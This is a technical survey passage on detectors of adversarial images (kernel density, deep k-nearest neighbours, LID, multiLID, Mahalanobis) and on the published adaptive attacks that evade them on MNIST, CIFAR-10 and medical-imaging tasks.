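The most direct way to judge whether an input's features are ordinary is to store the features of the training images and check which ones lie nearby. The kernel density score of Feinman and colleagues depends on how close the input's features are to those of training images in the predicted class. Deep k-nearest neighbours (2018) uses the labels of the closest training images. Attackers have evaded both, though on MNIST their adversarial images were visibly distorted.

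### The kernel density score

Suppose the classifier assigns an input $x$ to class $t$. Let $X_t$ be the set of training images with that label and $f$ the features at the last hidden layer. The density of $x$ is

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f(x)-f(s)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A training image whose features match those of $x$ exactly contributes 1 to the sum, and the contribution shrinks towards zero with distance. A high density means the input looks like an ordinary member of class $t$, so the anomaly score is $A(x) = -\log K(x)$. Carlini and Wagner's paper omits the minus sign in the exponent, which would make the most distant training images contribute the most. This is evidently a misprint, because their attack treats a high density as ordinary.

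The detector compares an input with training examples of its predicted class, not its true class. If an attacker makes the network label an image of a cat "dog", the detector compares the altered image with the training images of dogs.

The constant $\sigma$, called the bandwidth, decides which training images matter. Take a class with only three training images and two inputs, U and V:

| Input | Distances to the three images | Density with σ = 1 | Density with σ = 10 |
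|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 5, 5 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| V | 3, 3, 3 | 0.0001 | 0.91 |

With $\sigma = 1$, an image at distance 5 contributes $e^{-25}$, or almost nothing. U's density comes almost entirely from its one close neighbour and is about a thousand times V's. With $\sigma = 10$, the same image contributes 0.78, and V has the higher density because it is moderately close to all three images. An attacker therefore only needs to come close to a single training image when the bandwidth is narrow, but needs features near the class as a whole when it is wide.

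Feinman and colleagues recommend the bandwidth that makes the training data most likely under the density estimate. A bandwidth that is too small turns the density into a set of spikes with gaps between them, while one that is too large smooths over real gaps. A larger training set allows a smaller bandwidth.

The logarithm also matters to the attacker because, far from the data, it still slopes towards the nearest training image, while the density is almost flat and has a gradient near zero. When one neighbour at distance $d$ dominates the sum over $n$ images, $-\log K$ is approximately $d^2/\sigma^2 + \log n$. For U with $\sigma = 1$, this is $1 + \log 3$, or 2.1.

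### The original claims

Feinman and colleagues attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with several standard methods and measured how often an adversarial image had a lower density than its original. This happened for 90% to 98% of images on MNIST, depending on the attack, and for 70% to 99% on CIFAR-10. Their AUROC table covers only a detector that combines density with the dropout uncertainty score. That detector scored 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of street-view house numbers. Its lowest result was 72%, for the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10. Their curves show the combined detector doing better than density alone, so these AUROCs probably overstate how well density works by itself.

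All of the attacks were oblivious. In a small experiment on MNIST, the team also tracked the density estimates at each step of the basic iterative method. The density under the original class fell, the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the predicted label changed. The team took this pattern as a sign that the image moves towards the wrong class's region without entering it.

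An attacker can't reach the features of ordinary images just by running the same attack for longer. On CIFAR-10, images pushed well beyond the decision boundary had a lower density than their originals 98.8% of the time. Presumably the features overshoot the training data, because the classification loss doesn't penalise this. The attacker instead has to include the density in the objective or use an attack that stops early.

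### Failure on CIFAR-10, and a costlier break on MNIST

When Carlini and Wagner tested the detector on CIFAR-10 later in 2017, they began with their ordinary L2 attack, which ignores the detector and stops just past the decision boundary. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original. The detector uses a fixed threshold and does not compare such pairs, but a threshold that rejected most of the adversarial images would still tend to reject even more of the originals. They concluded that the defense cannot work on CIFAR-10, and did not need an adaptive attack there.

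This result seems to contradict the earlier table, in which 92% of the images from a Carlini–Wagner attack had a lower density, but the two experiments used different versions of the attack and different networks. Feinman and colleagues used the version that changes as few pixels as possible but changes those pixels drastically. Its mean L2 distortion was 2.70, and their network was only 82.6% accurate. Carlini and Wagner used their L2 attack, which could fool a 91.5% accurate network with a mean distortion of 0.169. The sixteen-fold difference in distortion could well explain why only the first set of images landed in sparse regions, though neither paper isolates the cause. The cause hardly matters for security, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works.

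On MNIST the detector caught the ordinary attack, so Carlini and Wagner used the two-phase method described earlier, which penalizes any anomaly score above the training median. The resulting images passed the detector, but their mean L2 distortion was 3.81, up from 2.05 on the unprotected network. People begin to notice something wrong with the digit at that level of distortion.

They also tested whether the attacker needs the defender's data. The white-box attack had worked with only 100 sampled training images, so they gave the defender the first 95% of the training set and the attacker the remaining 5%. The attacker built a separate density estimate from that 5%, and the attack worked just as well at the same distortion. This makes sense because the density estimate is an average, and a random sample from a class gives roughly the same density as the full class. Keeping the training images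 secret therefore protects little, though it might protect more if the bandwidth were so narrow that individual images determined the score.

### What the MNIST cost shows

The density detector raised distortion by 86%, more than most of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied. They believe this is because it is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a neural network to extract features. Earlier work had found that a closely related method, a support vector machine with the same bell-shaped kernel, resists adversarial examples on MNIST.

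Later measurements fit that explanation. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares raw MNIST pixels without a neural network. Fooling it took a mean L2 distortion of 2.19, compared with 1.40 for an ordinary network. So some of the density detector's strength probably comes from MNIST itself, where closeness to the training digits is meaningful even in pixel space.

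Sitawarin and Wagner note that nearest-neighbour methods are known to struggle on high-dimensional data, which includes most real data sets. Attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs also need much less distortion than attacks on MNIST. If a distortion of 0.169 fools the classifier, a detector could multiply the required distortion several times, as the dropout detector did, and the change would still be invisible. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers should not evaluate defenses on MNIST alone.

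### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a method that uses the labels of an input's neighbours at every layer rather than density. They reasoned that an adversarial image starts out among images of its true class and drifts towards the wrong class as it passes through the network, so its neighbours' labels should differ between layers.

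For each layer $\ell$, the method finds the $k$ training images whose features point in the most similar direction to those of $x$ and collects their labels in a list $\Omega_\ell$. It then computes the nonconformity of each candidate label $j$, which is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that carry a different label:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_\ell \big|\{\,i \in \Omega_\ell : i \ne j\,\}\big|.$$

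To judge whether a count is unusual, the method compares it with the counts $A$ for a calibration set of held-out clean images, each taken with its true label:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{a \in A : a \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}.$$

The predicted label is the one with the largest $p_j$, and that value is the prediction's credibility. Low credibility means that few clean images have as little support from their neighbours as the input does. One minus the credibility can serve as the anomaly score.

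For example, suppose an attacker has altered a handwritten 6, and the network has three layers with five neighbours each.

| Layer | Neighbours labelled 6 | Neighbours labelled 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 0 | 5 |

The nonconformity of label 5 is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6, and that of label 6 is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. If ten calibration images have nonconformities of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, two reach 6 and none reaches 9, so the method outputs "5" with a credibility of 0.2. A clean digit with a single dissenting neighbour would have a credibility of 0.6. Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 calibration images for MNIST.

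The neighbours determine both the label and the credibility, so an attacker doesn't have to balance two separate functions. Replacing neighbours of the true class with neighbours of a wrong class first changes the label and then raises the credibility.

The method barely affected accuracy on clean images (99.1% on MNIST, against 99.2% for the network alone). Against oblivious attacks, its accuracy depended heavily on how far the attack pushed the images. The low-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack cut the network's MNIST accuracy to 0.7%, but the neighbours still gave the right label for 94.4% of the images. With the basic iterative method, which pushes images further, the neighbours gave the right label for only 16.8%, and the figures were similar for house numbers and traffic signs. Papernot and McDaniel relied on credibility to flag the remaining errors, since it was low for most of them.

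As an adaptive attack, Papernot and McDaniel altered each image so that its first-layer features matched those of the most similar image from another class, hoping that the later layers' features would then match too. With an L-infinity limit of 0.3 on MNIST, the attack changed the predicted label for 19.6% of images. On house numbers, it succeeded for 70.0% with a limit of only 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel argued that the successful images were ambiguous or showed the wrong digit even to a person. For images where that is true, the classifier made no real mistake. Even so, the 70% success rate was worrying, especially because the attack was harder than necessary. An attacker only needs a majority of the nearest neighbours to come from another class, and does not have to match any one image.

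### Attacking through the sorting step

A more direct attack would follow the gradient of the neighbour counts, but that gradient is useless because it is zero almost everywhere. The method sorts training images by distance and counts only the first $k$, and a tiny change to the input usually does not change which images those are. The counts change only in jumps, when two images swap places at the cut-off.

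In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019), the attackers replaced the vote with a smooth approximation. An image votes if its distance is below $\eta$, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, so they put an S-shaped curve in place of the sharp step:

$$\text{minimize}\;\sum_\ell \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, S\big(\|f_\ell(s_i)-f_\ell(x')\|_2 - \eta_\ell\big), \qquad S(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4u}}.$$

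The $s_i$ are $m$ training images chosen as guides, with $w_i = 1$ for guides of the target class and $-1$ for guides of the true class. A target-class guide that lies 0.5 outside the cut-off adds 0.88 to the loss, and one 0.5 inside adds 0.12. Unlike the real vote, the loss falls smoothly between these two distances. To save computation, Sitawarin and Wagner fixed each $\eta_\ell$ at its average over the training set and chose the guides once, all from the target class.

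On MNIST, with an L-infinity limit of 0.2, this attack cut the accuracy of deep k-nearest neighbours from 98.8% to 17.4%. The older first-layer attack, rerun at the same limit, left accuracy at 88.9%. At a limit of 0.3, the new attack reduced it to zero.

Those figures don't account for credibility, which was below 0.1 for most of the adversarial images. If the defender rejects everything below that value, the bypass rate is 28% for images made at the 0.2 limit and 43% for those at 0.3. The same threshold also lowers accuracy on clean images to 91.2%. Clean images come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so a threshold of 0.1 rejects up to about 10% of them. The attack was not designed to raise credibility. When Sitawarin and Wagner allowed it an L2 distortion of about 3.4, accuracy fell to 0.6% and the mean credibility of the successful images rose to 0.38, compared with 0.66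 for clean ones.

*AdvKnn* (2019) uses a different approximation. It trains a differentiable block to predict the distribution of the nearest neighbours and takes the gradients from that block.

### A stronger attack and a better measure of cost

The 2019 attack left its guides and cut-off fixed while the image moved, so they became less and less accurate. In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner recalculated both every few steps. They chose half of the guides from the true class, to push those images out of the neighbourhood. They also started some runs from nearby training images of the wrong class, because runs that started at the original sometimes got stuck. In place of the S-shaped curve, they used a loss that falls to zero once a guide is on the right side of the cut-off:

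$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big\{w_i\big(\|s_i-x'\|_2^2-\eta^2\big)+\Delta,\;0\big\} + c\,\|x'-x\|_2^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is a tiny margin that prevents ties. For deep k-nearest neighbours, the attack measures the distances between features instead of pixels and sums the first part over the layers.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers offer a rare chance to compare an attack's distortion with the smallest possible one. An exact method by Yang and colleagues computes this minimum when $k = 1$ and distances are between raw pixels. On a small task, telling 3s from 5s, the mean minimum distortion was 2.48. The 2020 attack gave a mean of 2.75, which is 11% too high, but took about 5 minutes compared with 30 hours for the exact method. The 2019 attack gave 3.43, which overstates the classifier's robustness by 39%. For larger $k$ the exact problem is intractable, because the number of possible sets of neighbours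 grows exponentially.

The 2020 attack fooled defenses that combine nearest neighbours with a neural network on every one of 100 MNIST test images. The table gives the mean L2 distortion it needed. Sitawarin and Wagner used the Carlini–Wagner attack on the networks alone.

| Classifier | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.40 | 2.83 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours, all layers | 1.75 | 2.46 |
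| Nearest neighbours at one late layer | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| Nearest neighbours on pooled, compressed features | 1.26 | 2.40 |

Deep k-nearest neighbours increased the perturbation needed to fool an ordinary network by 26%, while adversarial training doubled it. Adding deep k-nearest neighbours to the adversarially trained network seems to have made it easier to fool. This last result may be partly an artefact, because the comparison mixes two attacks and all of the figures are upper limits on the perturbation needed.

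These low-distortion adversarial images have very low credibility, so a detector would reject most of them. To measure the distortion needed for higher credibility, Sitawarin and Wagner kept an image only if nearly all of its neighbours came from the target class. The mean distortion was 3.39 when at least about 98% of the neighbours did (a credibility of 0.275 or more) and 4.03 when all of them did (a credibility of 1). Changes of that size are clearly visible and contain recognisable parts of the target digit. Sitawarin and Wagner suggested that credibility might be a good filter for MNIST, but warned that a better attack could prove otherwise.

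The warning should be taken seriously because the modified attack differed only in its rule for keeping images, and its loss was still designed to find the smallest distortion that would change the label. An attacker also rarely needs a credibility of 0.275, since a defender who rejects everything below 0.1 already loses nearly 8 percentage points of clean accuracy. The distortion needed to evade a usable version of the detector is therefore probably below 3.39, though it may still be visible, as it was for the density detector.

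### Tests from 2026

Later work applies neighbour-based scores to larger models. *GeoDetect* (2026) uses one with CLIP, which maps images and captions into a shared feature space, and scores each image by its 10 nearest neighbours within a batch of clean images. Its adaptive attacks include the selective method and a joint objective. For the joint objective, the attacker optimizes against one clean batch and the detector uses another, so the attack cannot exploit the quirks of a single batch.

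This is a sensible check for unstable gradients, but it makes the attacker weaker than a white-box attacker, who would know the detector's reference images. The 5% experiment on MNIST suggests the difference can be small when the score averages over a whole class. With 10 neighbours from a batch of 128, each image has far more influence on the score. An attacker who knew the real batch might do better, so a worst-case evaluation needs to include that attack too.

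*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports adaptive attacks on related CIFAR-10 detectors, which measure distance using the mean and covariance of the features instead of stored neighbours. The attacks reduced detection to 0%, and penalizing one detector's score was enough to evade another that used the same features. These attacks altered the images much more than the earlier experiments did, with an L2 distortion of about 8, so the result gives little indication of the smallest distortion needed to evade the detectors.

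One of those detectors at first appeared to catch every adaptive image, but its threshold had been set on the same images used to fit it, and it wrongly flagged 77% of new clean images. Neighbour-based scores are especially prone to this error because a training image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and adds 1 to its own density sum. A threshold set on the training images is therefore too strict for new images.

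## Local intrinsic dimensionality detectors

The kernel density score depends on how close an input's features lie to those of training images. In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a score that depends only on the relative sizes of the distances to the input's nearest neighbours. To motivate it, they drew a scatter of points in which a normal example and an adversarial one had the same number of neighbours (50), mean distance to them (0.19) and kernel density (0.92). The LID, however, was about 1.5 for the normal example and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

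A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detected standard attacks better than earlier detectors and withstood an adaptive attack by its designers. The same year, other researchers evaded it with an attack that did not take the detector into account.

### From volume growth to an estimate

Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In $m$ dimensions, volume grows in proportion to $r^m$, so the volumes at two radii reveal the dimension:

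$$\frac{V_2}{V_1} = \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

For the circle this gives $\ln 4/\ln 2 = 2$, and for the ball $\ln 8/\ln 2 = 3$. In a data set, the number of points within a given distance can stand in for volume. If 10 training images lie within distance 1 of an input and 40 lie within distance 2, the data around that input spreads out like a two-dimensional surface, even if each feature vector contains hundreds of numbers.

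The formal definition, which Houle gave in 2017, uses probability instead of counts. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{LID}_F(r) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{\ln\big(F((1+\epsilon)r)/F(r)\big)}{\ln(1+\epsilon)} = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

and the LID of $x$ is the limit of this quantity as $r$ shrinks to zero. If $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$, the right-hand side equals $m$. On real data the result is usually not a whole number.

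Nobody knows $F$ for real data, so the detector estimates the dimension from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours. Suppose that inside this neighbourhood $F(r) = (r/r_k)^m$. Each distance then has probability density $m\,r^{m-1}/r_k^m$, and the log-likelihood of all $k$ distances is

$$k\ln m + (m-1)\sum_{i=1}^k \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k} - k\ln r_k.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $k/m + \sum_i \ln(r_i/r_k) = 0$, and solving for $m$ gives the estimator:

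$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Amsaleg and colleagues published this maximum-likelihood estimator in 2015 along with several others. According to *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), several later works on adversarial inputs use it.

With four neighbours, the estimate works out as follows:

| Distances to the neighbours | Sum of the logarithms | LID estimate |
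|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −2.37 | 1.7 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | −2.37 | 1.7 |
| 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4 | −0.32 | 12.5 |

The LID estimate depends on the ratios between the distances to an input's neighbours, not on how close those neighbours are, so multiplying every distance by ten leaves it unchanged. It is low when the neighbours begin near the input and thin out gradually, and high when an empty gap surrounds the input and many neighbours lie beyond it at almost the same distance.

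One would expect such a gap around an input that lies off the data manifold. For example, if a point on a flat surface has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, lifting it 3 units straight off the surface changes those distances, by Pythagoras, to 3.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 5, and the estimate rises from 1.7 to 4.2. Ma and colleagues add that an adversarial change can use every dimension of the input space, while clean data varies along only a few. They also expect the neighbours of an adversarial input to come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

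### The detector and its results

Searching the whole training set for neighbours is slow, so Ma and colleagues search a random batch of 100 clean images. They train the detector in four steps:

1. Take a batch of clean images. Make an adversarial version of each one and a noisy version with the same amount of distortion.
2. At every layer, find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each image among the clean batch and compute the LID estimate. They used $k = 20$ for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and $k = 30$ for the SVHN house numbers.
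3. Collect the estimates into a vector with one entry per layer, which makes 26 entries for their CIFAR-10 network.
4. Train a logistic regression to separate the adversarial vectors from the clean and noisy ones.

In use, the detector compares each new image with a batch of clean training images.

These neighbourhoods are only loosely local. A batch of 100 images from ten classes contains about ten images per class, so 20 neighbours must include images from other classes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on such small samples, but argue that training the logistic regression more than compensates for this instability. Batches of 1,000 images improved detection further.

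The table gives their AUROC figures, with noisy images counted as harmless. For each column, they trained and tested the detector on the same attack.

| Data | Fast gradient method | Iterative, stops once the label is wrong | Iterative, 50 steps | Saliency map (few pixels) | Carlini–Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 82.5% | 99.8% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
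| SVHN | 97.6% | 87.6% | 99.7% | 95.1% | 97.6% |

The LID detector beat the combination of kernel density and dropout uncertainty in all fifteen cases. That combination scored 93.8% against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. An LID detector trained only on the fast gradient method scored 93.3% against the same attack, which suggested that different attacks affect LID estimates in similar ways. On CIFAR-10, these effects appeared only in the late layers. Estimates from the convolutional layers, which make up most of the network, did little to separate adversarial images from the rest.

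In a footnote, Ma and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. They ran each attack with its default parameters and did not search for the strongest version. They also left robustness to different levels of attack confidence for future work, and sensitivity to attack confidence turned out to be the detector's main weakness.

### The designers' adaptive test

Ma and colleagues tested the detector against a white-box attacker by adding a LID penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

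$$\text{minimize}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\big(\mathrm{loss}(x') + \mathrm{loss}_{\mathrm{LID}}(x')\big).$$

They computed the penalty at the layer just before the softmax and used binary search to choose $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 1,000,000. They ran the attack on 1,000 clean images from each data set, against the full detector and against a simpler one that used only the penalized layer. The attack always failed against the full detector. It failed against the single-layer detector 100% of the time on MNIST, 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on SVHN. They concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective does not make detection harder.

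The test against the full detector had an obvious weakness, because the attack penalized only one layer while the detector used all of them. The single-layer test did not have this flaw, and the attack still almost never worked there.

But a failure rate near 100% is suspicious, since the attack had no distortion limit. An attacker with no limit could replace the image with a clean photograph of another class, which the classifier would label as that class and the detector would almost certainly accept. Successful inputs therefore existed, but the attack's search was not finding them. Athalye and colleagues made this point when they examined the detector in 2018.

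They traced the problem to the choice of neighbours. The LID penalty has a gradient, unlike the vote in deep k-nearest neighbours, but the gradient treats the current $k$ neighbours as fixed. Suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, and a fifth training image is at 4.1. The estimate falls if the fourth neighbour gets further away, so gradient steps tend to increase this distance. If it grew to 8 while the others stayed the same, the estimate for the original four neighbours would drop from 12.5 to 1.7. But the image at 4.1 would become the fourth neighbour, so this large change would only lower the actual estimate to 10.2.

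Athalye and colleagues found that gradient attacks with the LID penalty produced images that either failed to fool the classifier or failed to evade the detector. The designers' test had measured how hard it is to minimize this particular penalty, which is weak evidence of how hard the detector is to evade.

### High-confidence examples pass unnoticed

Athalye and colleagues obtained a detector that Ma and colleagues had trained on the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, and trained another on the fast gradient sign method. They then generated high-confidence adversarial examples with small L-infinity distortion using only the classifier, rather than trying to repair the penalty. On CIFAR-10, with distortion limited to 0.015, these examples cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unmodified test images.

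Their summary table instead gives an accuracy of 5% at a limit of 0.031. A looser limit should not help the classifier, so the two figures probably measure different things. They would be consistent if the 5% includes the 3% or so of adversarial images that the detector caught.

Ma and colleagues had told Athalye and colleagues that they intended LID only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. The result matters for that purpose too, because Athalye and colleagues ask whether a high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks, and their own examples suggest it is a by-product. A later comparison in *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) also suggests this. There, a LID detector scored AUROCs of only 51% to 70% against four attacks on face recognition, including ones that use stickers, glasses and masks.

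It is less clear why a wider margin helps the attacker. Ma and colleagues attribute an adversarial image's high LID to its having neighbours from several surfaces, which seems most likely when the image has only just crossed a class boundary. An image further inside the wrong class might have neighbours much like those of a clean image. But going further past the boundary isn't enough to evade the detector. The 50-step iterative attack also pushes images well past it, and the LID detector had its highest AUROCs against that attack. Those images had a mean L2 distortion of 3.39 on CIFAR-10, about nine times that of the Carlini–Wagner examples, so their features may have overshot the wrong class.

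### Detection depends on the attack's confidence

The obvious response is to train the detector on high-confidence examples. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tried this with the networks that Ma and colleagues had released. They varied the margin $\kappa$ of the Carlini–Wagner attack, trained a separate detector for each value, and tested each detector on the same attack it had trained on.

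| Margin κ | CIFAR-10: detected | CIFAR-10: AUROC | MNIST: detected | MNIST: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 99% | 59% | 89% |
| 10 | 65% | 94% | 54% | 86% |
| 20 | 43% | 83% | 37% | 79% |
| 30 | 43% | 83% | 31% | 78% |
| 40 | 40% | 83% | 49% | 82% |

The CIFAR-10 AUROC at $\kappa = 0$ matches the original claim. On MNIST it is ten percentage points lower, perhaps because the attack settings differ. The AUROCs are safer to compare than the detection rates, which are given without a false-positive rate, but both show the same decline between $\kappa = 0$ and $\kappa = 20$.

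In practice, a defender doesn't know which $\kappa$ an attacker will choose. When Lu and colleagues trained one detector on examples from all five values, its detection rate was at most 45% for every value on both data sets. Even at $\kappa = 0$ on CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 89% to 45%. This surprised them, since the detector had five times as many adversarial examples to learn from. A likely reason is that logistic regression draws a single linear boundary, which may not suit examples whose LID values differ with the margin.

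They also tried the elastic-net attack, which extends the Carlini–Wagner attack by penalizing the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At $\kappa = 0$ on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of the Carlini–Wagner examples but only 43% or 65% of the elastic-net examples, depending on the rule for selecting the final image, even though it had been trained on the elastic-net examples.

In a last experiment, Lu and colleagues made adversarial examples on one network and used them against another. On MNIST with $\kappa = 40$, the detector caught 36% of the transferred Carlini–Wagner examples, compared with 49% of those made directly on the target network. Without the detector, the target network correctly labeled only 5% of the transferred images, so by subtraction about 61% of them fooled the network and passed the detector. For one version of the elastic-net attack, the figure was 68%.

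The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. The detector caught only 18% of the transferred Carlini–Wagner examples at $\kappa = 40$, but the target network still labelled 84% of all the transferred examples correctly, so most were not successful adversarial examples. Only about 10% both fooled the network and escaped detection. The claim that LID misses transferred examples therefore rests mainly on the MNIST results.

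### Evading LID through a different penalty

A second test of the LID penalty used medical images. In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) attacked one network that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and another that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. LID detectors caught ordinary attacks on these networks almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 99% to 100%.

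Yao and colleagues explain this with a short derivation. Suppose an attacker wants to change the label of a two-class network from 0 to 1. The gradient of the classification loss with respect to feature $i$ of the last hidden layer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} = (1-p_1)(w_{i0}-w_{i1}),$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of class 1 and $w_{i0}$ and $w_{i1}$ are the fixed weights that connect the feature to the two logits. The factor $1-p_1$ is always positive, so the sign never changes. Every attack step pushes each feature in the same direction, and the features end up far from the clean data. From far enough away, all training images are at nearly the same distance, which makes the LID estimate high. With more than two classes, as the team showed in a longer version, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), the argument holds only for features whose weight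 is largest for the target class. This may be one reason why LID worked so well on these two-class medical tasks.

They then compared several penalties that an adaptive attacker might add to the classification loss, with an L-infinity limit of 1/256. The table shows the LID detector's AUROC against three of them.

| Penalty | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 93.4% | 77.1% |
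| Kernel density | 90.9% | 71.7% |
| Gaussian mixture at every layer | 78.3% | 53.6% |

Penalizing LID was the least effective of the three penalties against the LID detector. The team's own penalty, which doesn't compute LID, gave the best results. For each layer, they fit a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) to the clean features of the target class. The attack then pulls the altered image's features towards the centre of the most likely Gaussian. The centres stay fixed as the image changes, so the attack avoids the problem of changing neighbours. Once the features lie among those of clean images, their distances to their neighbours also tend to look normal.

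This left the detector close to chance on chest X-rays, but with some ability to detect the attack on retinal photographs. Yao and colleagues found that a larger distortion limit weakened the detectors further. An attacker who knew the network's architecture but not its weights could still lower the LID detector's AUROC on retinal photographs from 99.5% to 68% with a limit of 4/256, although fewer of the images then fooled the classifier.

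Features of medical images are unusually easy to manipulate. A stress test with a limit of 1/256 raised the mean activation of a late layer by 1.67 on retinal photographs but only 0.07 on CIFAR-10. The penalty might therefore work less well on ordinary photographs.

### multiLID

The best-known later variant keeps more of the distance information. *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) points out that the standard LID estimate averages over near and distant neighbours and can hide differences between them. For example, the distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1.82, 1.82, 1.82, 4 both give an estimate of 1.7. The estimate is also noisiest where it is high, because its standard deviation is roughly the LID divided by $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours. For a LID of 12.5 and 20 neighbours, that is 2.8.

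Their method, multiLID, skips the averaging and gives the detector each neighbour's term separately:

$$\mathrm{multiLID}(x)_i = -\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,k.$$

In the example above, the two sets of distances now give different vectors, (1.39, 0.69, 0.29, 0) and (0.79, 0.79, 0.79, 0). With 20 neighbours and 13 layers, the detector receives 260 numbers per image instead of 13. Lorenz and colleagues also replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can fit curved boundaries.

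They tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and reported an AUROC of 100% in every case. The original LID detector had scored only 62% against the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) later used the same method to recognize AI-generated images.

All six attacks were oblivious, and each detector was trained and tested on the same attack with the same settings. Lorenz and colleagues say that they do not claim to have solved the actual problem, and that anyone deploying the detector would need to check it against attackers who disguise their inputs.

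Their appendix shows how much the perfect scores depend on knowing the attack. On ImageNet, a detector trained on the fast gradient sign method had an AUROC of 52% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is close to chance. Some detectors with a perfect AUROC on a new attack were also useless in practice. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, had an AUROC of 100% against the basic iterative method but an accuracy of only 54%. Its scores separated clean from adversarial images perfectly, but the threshold learned from DeepFool was misplaced. If the detector accepted nearly all clean images, as it did in the matched tests, it must have accepted most of the adversarial ones too.

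Lorenz and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack against multiLID, and nobody else seems to have published one. The random forest has no useful gradient and the nearest neighbours still change as the attack alters the image, so a direct penalty on the score would probably fail, as it did for LID. This failure would not make the detector secure, because feature matching needs no gradient from the score. A natural first attempt would be to match the features of a set of altered images to those of a set of clean ones across all layers, as Kaya and colleagues did.

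## Mahalanobis distance detectors

The Mahalanobis detector that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 scores an input by its distance from the nearest class average in feature space, using a shared measure of how features spread around those averages. Kernel density, nearest-neighbour and LID scores instead compare the input with individual training images. Direct attacks on LID failed because an input's neighbours change as the image changes. The Mahalanobis score doesn't have this problem because it has a simple gradient and doesn't use neighbours.

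Even so, the evidence against this detector is less direct than the evidence against LID, because several of the adaptive tests involve a task other than hiding a slightly altered, misclassified photograph from the detector.

### A distance that depends on direction

Let $f(x)$ be the features of $x$ at one layer, and let class $c$ have $N_c$ of the $N$ training images. The detector needs the mean of each class and one covariance matrix for all of them:

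$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top.$$

The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$A(x) = \min_c\; \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

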